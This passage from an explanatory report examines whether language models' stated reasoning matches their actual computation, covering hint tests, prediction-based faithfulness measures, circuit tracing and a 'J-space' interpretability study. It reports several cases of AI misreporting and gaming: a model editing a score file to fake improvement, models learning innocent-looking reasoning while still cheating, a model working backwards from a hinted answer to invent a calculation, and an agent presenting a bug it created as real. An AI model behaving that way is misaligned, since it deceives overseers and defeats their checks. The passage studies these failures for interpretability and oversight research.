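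The average was 69.7%, and single models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size explained little of the difference.

These rates are higher than those of 2025, but they are a poor measure of progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. The rates also depend on the judging method. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with the main judge and 98.9% with a second method that began by searching for keywords. Some switches may also have happened by chance. In a sixth condition, Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models still switched to it 186 times. A model that switches by chance has no influence to acknowledge, and such cases would affect the smallest group in the table most.

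Young also searched the private reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but that word is too strong because the prompt asked the model to select one option and did not ask for its reasons. Still, a user who sees only the answer learns much less than someone who can read the reasoning.

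Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. For some of their models, more than half of the reasoning that hint tests classed as unfaithful counted as faithful under other tests. Models allowed to reason for longer also mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The argument is a good reason not to call the rest of an explanation false because it omits the hint. It is less persuasive about the omission itself, since the hint is the one fact that accounts for the changed answer.

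### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests only work when hints influence a model's answers, a weakness that developers try to remove. If a model ignores hints, the tests can't show whether its explanations are true. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested instead whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions.

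If a model refuses a loan because of "a large debt and no steady income", for example, a reader should expect it to approve the same applicant once the debt is gone. Mayne and colleagues took real records about such things as heart disease, income and staff leaving a company. They paired each case with another that differed in at most two facts. Five language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once without its explanation of the first and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

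gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Gains averaged 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle and again spared the women.

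A helpful explanation might contain nothing that only the model could know. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families showed smaller drops. A model's own explanation is therefore more useful, but another model's explanation provides roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit apparently comes from a sensible guess at why anyone would give that answer.

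All the predictors were language models, which can be poor substitutes for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test that included human users, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive. Tests of prediction, like tests of fidelity, still compare only outputs.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Circuit tracing lets researchers directly compare a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with the computation that produced it. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

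They found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other worked out the last digit, using the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these are enough to determine the answer. If the estimate puts the sum in the nineties, for instance, only 95 ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: 6 plus 9 is 15, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a correct way to add, but the model had not used it. It probably learned to add and to explain addition separately during training. Text that explains addition nearly always describes carrying, while the model's internal method only had to produce right answers.

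In a second, more worrying case from the same study, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem it could not easily compute, along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4.

Checking every answer by tracing circuits takes too much work. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) automate part of this check by translating the model's internal activity into words at each token of its reasoning. They train a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the written reasoning doesn't match the computation.

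### What a model is able to report

The addition experiment suggests that a model can't explain some of its own processing. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which processing a model can explain and which it can't. They used the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of neurons. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens gives a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The researchers call the part of the activity made up of a few such patterns the J-space.

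In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" patterns, changing nothing else, and the model now answered "Rugby".

The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens is designed to find patterns that affect what the model says. For a better test, the researchers started from a different measurement, the model's whole internal pattern for a concept, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation. But when they adjusted both parts to equal strength and swapped each in turn, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also stopped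 the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the remainder had no effect.

The J-space also contains intermediate steps of reasoning that the model doesn't write out. A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has to identify the spider first, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 problems with one hidden step, such swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the one that fit the replacement 70% of the time.

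Other processing does not depend on the J-space. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model text with lines of about 46 characters. The model broke its own lines in roughly the right place, and no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Changing those numbers moved the answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. So the model used the length to place line breaks without being in a position to report it, and brought it into the J-space only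 when a question required it. Its answer about the length was true, but it was not a report of the process that had placed the line breaks.

About 25 patterns are active in the J-space at a time, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Much of the remaining variation concerns grammar and bookkeeping, so it doesn't follow that nine tenths of the model's reasons are hidden. With the J-space suppressed, the model could do almost no multi-step reasoning but could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps, presumably because the written steps held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

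The study did not test explanations of arithmetic, but its results fit the addition experiment. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order. A model could therefore be right to say that it got 21 and then 42. How it added 4 and 17 may be as inaccessible to it as the estimate and the last digit were to the older model. This suggests the hypothesis that self-explanations are more likely to be accurate about intermediate conclusions in a chain of reasoning than about practised skills and quick judgments. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, reveals little in the first third of the layers, and does not show how concepts relate to one another.

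A model may also fail to report something it could report. Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's score but edited the score file instead. As the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". There may also be less written reasoning to check, since models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to a December 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute.

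### People's reports of their own reasons

People also give false reasons without lying. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers asked people to explain their behaviour after something had influenced it. In one of their own experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

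Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior by working out a plausible cause, much as an observer would. Language models closely resemble people in this respect. The models Turpin tested also chose options because of their position and gave other reasons, and Mayne and colleagues found that an outside model's explanations of a model's decisions were nearly as useful as the model's own.

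The comparison fails in several ways. Nisbett and Wilson could not have a shopper repeat a choice without remembering the first one, so they inferred what influenced shoppers from many people's choices. Researchers can run a model again from the same starting point, with and without a cue, and can also change its internal states to see whether its report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses this second method because researchers cannot tell an accurate report of an internal state from an invented one through conversation alone. The researchers inserted known concepts into models' internal activity, and in certain scenarios the models noticed the concepts and named them correctly.

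Barez and colleagues add that society has other ways to check people. A doctor has a licence and keeps records that others can examine, but users often accept a model's reasoning without such evidence. Training can also accidentally separate a model's stated reasoning from the process that produces its answers, and people do not normally undergo training that does this to them. Human confabulation is therefore a weak excuse for accepting unfaithful explanations from machines.

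### Training models to describe themselves

Training on answers alone does not seem to make explanations faithful. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to exploit hints for reward, but the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Rewarding models for reasoning that looks harmless can be worse. Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way kept cheating but learned to write innocent-looking reasoning.

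Developers can instead reward explanations for being accurate. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) turns the prediction test into a training method by rewarding reasoning that lets another program predict the model's answers to altered questions. The researchers do not need to know the model's true reasons in advance, because they can compare the predictions with its actual answers. Like the prediction test, this method checks only the model's outputs.

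In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers measured features and other internal properties of a model, then trained models to describe them in words. Before this training, the models often couldn't do so. A model learned to describe itself more accurately than other models learned to describe it. Models needed little data for this, doing about as well as a simple lookup method with 0.8% of the training examples. Training changes the model, so its explanations describe the model as it was before training.

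A model can describe itself accurately without introspection. In an experiment from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained a small model to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a randomly chosen word. Afterwards, the model could predict its own first word, although it had not been trained on questions about itself. It had learned to associate each question with a word, and that association could produce both the first word of the answer and the prediction.

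Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. In the July 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give answers based on ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without any interruption, in situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug, created one itself and had to summarise its progress. On a scale where 0 means openly admitting to creating the bug and 1 means presenting it as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the ethics-related patterns in the J-space raised it to 0.22.

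That is a promising way to make a model more honest, but it complicates testing its explanations. Suppose a bank trains its model to say that it ignores applicants' postcodes. The model may come to ignore them, or only learn to say that it does. The bank would have to change the postcodes and compare the decisions to find out.

### When an untrue account is still useful

A model can misreport how it reached an answer and still give good reasons for accepting that answer. The school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described proves that 36 and 59 make 95, and a reader can check every step. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this argument, in which a model might reach a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then defend the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. A doctor can verify the textbook reasons and may not need to know about the matching.

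This argument is strong when the reasons are enough to establish the answer and the reader can check them. Mathematical proofs and working computer code come closest to meeting both conditions. In the false trigonometry derivation, anyone with a calculator could find that the value of 0.8 was invented. Diagnosis is harder, since textbook reasons usually make a diagnosis likely without settling it, and a tired doctor may find a fluent argument easier to accept than to test. Barez and colleagues looked at 1,000 papers that used chains of thought and found that 14 of the 35 medical ones relied on the reasoning as a true account of the model's computation.

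A checkable justification also covers only a single answer. Suppose a bank allows its model to make exceptions for people who have a large debt and no steady income. Two such applicants both have clean payment records. The model refuses one in a letter that mentions her debt and approves the other in a letter that mentions his payment record. Both letters are true, and a loan officer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Neither letter gives the reason for the difference, which might be where the two applicants live. To find that out, someone would have to change only her postcode and run the model again.
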